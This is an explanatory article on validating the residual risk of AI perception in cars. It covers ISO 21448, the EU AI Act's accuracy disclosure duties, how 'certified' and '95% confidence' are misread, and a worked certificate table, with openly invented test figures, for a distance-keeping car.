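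ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise in a car when nothing is broken, such as an inaccurate distance estimate from a camera. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard requires the manufacturer to set an acceptance criterion (the highest risk it may leave) and a validation target (the test result that would show that the car meets the criterion). The manufacturer must also consider hazardous situations that nobody has identified yet and keep monitoring the car after release.

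The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking when there is no obstacle. Unintended braking must be no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If a country's drivers cover 700 billion km a year and have 350,000 such collisions, that is one per 2 million km. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would have to drive 6 million km without any unintended braking. The example assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. A phantom object that appears at the same junction every day would violate this assumption.

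For more automated cars, the same calculation gives test distances that no company could drive. But a draft of a related document, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the testing and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

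ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of reasoning to AI components in cars. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's machine learning guidance is for applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that the system's data represent those conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap sets out principles for AI safety but does not set certification requirements.

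The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers must take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 13, as quoted on RGPD's *Article 13* page, requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Recital 74, which explains the purpose of these rules, urges providers to avoid misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*).

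A declared accuracy of 99% could meet the wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act even if the provider doesn't say whether it was measured on 100 images or a million, or whether the errors cluster. Article 15 leaves such details to benchmarks and measurement methods that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard these provisions are to put into practice, to help the people who write those methods.

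The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed their start dates. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under section A of the Act's Annex I.

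Cars and aircraft are in section B, where the Act leaves most requirements to each sector's own laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the 2026 regulation also moved machinery to section B. A March 2026 regulation (European Union, 2026) confirms that type-approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving systems of fully automated vehicles against separate technical specifications. Articles 13 and 15 therefore impose no direct duty for the distance-keeping car, but they are still a useful model.

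### How people read "certified" and "95% confidence"

Engineers call a network certified when a theorem covers its answer, while the public usually takes the word to mean that an authority has approved a product. Neither sense implies that the answer is right. For example, a classifier labelled a black swan as a hook, and that answer was certified. There seems to be little direct research on how drivers, buyers or officials understand "certified" and "guaranteed", but there is better evidence about the statistical terms that would appear beside them.

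Zhao and colleagues point out that "95% confidence" has two different meanings. In the classical sense, a system worse than the stated limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the Bayesian sense, the system meets the limit with 95% probability, given the prior and the test results. Readers tend to assume the Bayesian meaning, even when the engineers used the classical one.

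The difference can be large. Suppose only one design in 100 meets a limit of one failure in a million drives, and the other 99 miss it narrowly. Each design makes three million test drives. The good design almost certainly passes, and about five of the other 99 pass by luck. So about five of the six designs that pass with "95% confidence" miss the limit.

People can also misread a clean record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns them not to conclude that a drug is safe because "no serious adverse effects were seen". It tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A fleet operator can ask the same about a camera with no recorded errors above its bound. The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit on the failure rate as an estimate of the rate. After 3,000 clean drives, the upper limit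 is about 0.1%, but the rate is probably well below that and could be zero.

### A statement for the distance-keeping car

The table gives a statement for the car, with invented test results. The last column gives each item's source. "Suggested" marks additions based on the arguments above rather than on a standard or law.

| Item | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Property | On drives of up to one hour, the true gap to the vehicle ahead stays at least 5 m. | ISO 21448 (acceptance criterion) |
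| Assumption | The camera never over-estimates the gap by more than 0.5 m during the drive. Brakes and road grip stay within their listed limits. | Li and colleagues' reporting guidelines |
| Source of the bound | Engineers fixed 0.5 m from earlier recordings, before the test drives began. | Suggested |
| Measured coverage | The error exceeded 0.5 m in 2 of 3,000 randomly chosen drives. The 95% upper limit is 0.21% of drives. | AI Act, Article 15 (accuracy and metrics); sample size and limit suggested |
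| Conditions of use | Dry motorways in daylight, with the sun at least 15 degrees above the horizon and speeds up to 100 km/h. No protection against deliberate attack. | AI Act, Article 13 (circumstances that affect accuracy) |
| Consequence of violation | A lasting over-estimate of 3 m reduces the true gap to 2.5 m. One of 5.5 m or more can cause a collision. | Suggested |
| Monitor | Compares camera and radar, then slows the car. Missed at most 5% of failures, calibrated on 99 failures from deliberate tests in spray and low sun. | AI Act, Article 15 (backup plans as one option); miss rate suggested |
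| Events that void the certificate | A new camera, windscreen or network version, or 12 or more violations in 3,000 drives by cars with reference sensors. | ISO 21448 (monitoring after release); triggers suggested |
| Date of review | 1 June 2027, or earlier if an event above occurs. | Suggested |

Suppose brake failures and other causes that don't violate the assumption add at most one dangerous drive in 100,000. The inequality then gives a total of about 0.211%, or one drive in 470. Most violations would shorten the gap without causing contact, so collisions would be rarer than that.

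If the monitor caught 95% of these failures in time, the total would fall to about one drive in 8,700. The statement should not use that figure as its main result, because the monitor may do worse on failures in ordinary daylight. The 99 failures came from spray and low sun, which the conditions of use exclude. If engineers can show that the monitor catches daylight failures as well, they can revise the figure.

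The trigger is set at 12 violations because, if the true rate were 0.21%, a sample of 3,000 drives would contain 12 or more only about 3% of the time. Reaching 12 would therefore be good evidence that the rate had risen. The trigger works only if some cars carry sensors accurate enough to reveal the camera's errors.

Li and colleagues would also include the range of starting conditions, because many safety proofs hold only for systems that start in certain states. For this car, the certificate should give the smallest gap and the highest closing speed at which the driver may switch the system on. They would also add a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes when the assumption does. For example, if the bound were 1 m instead of 0.5 m, the car would have to keep an estimated gap of 6 m, and fewer drives would exceed the bound. They also cite a proof that allows at most k missing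 measurements in any m consecutive ones. A similar limit on bad images would suit a car that can tolerate one bad image but not 17.

Hardly anyone will read nine rows of conditions. A driver who has to accept them before setting off will do so without reading them, and the maker may then blame the driver for ignoring them. Article 13 contains the same tension, since it requires instructions to be both concise and complete.

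A certificate can be reported in layers, with the level of detail suited to each reader. The driver sees two sentences: "In dry daylight on motorways, this car may come closer than 5 metres to the vehicle ahead in up to 1 drive in 470. Watch the gap yourself, and do not use the system in rain or low sun." The fleet operator gets the table, and a safety assessor gets the proof, the test data and the code.

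Layers can also hide bad news if the short version gives the one-in-a-billion figure from the proof and the 0.21% appears only in an appendix. The short version should therefore give the total risk, including the chance that the assumption fails, and name the most common condition in which the certificate does not apply. Makers can test the short version by showing it to drivers and asking what they would do when it starts to rain.
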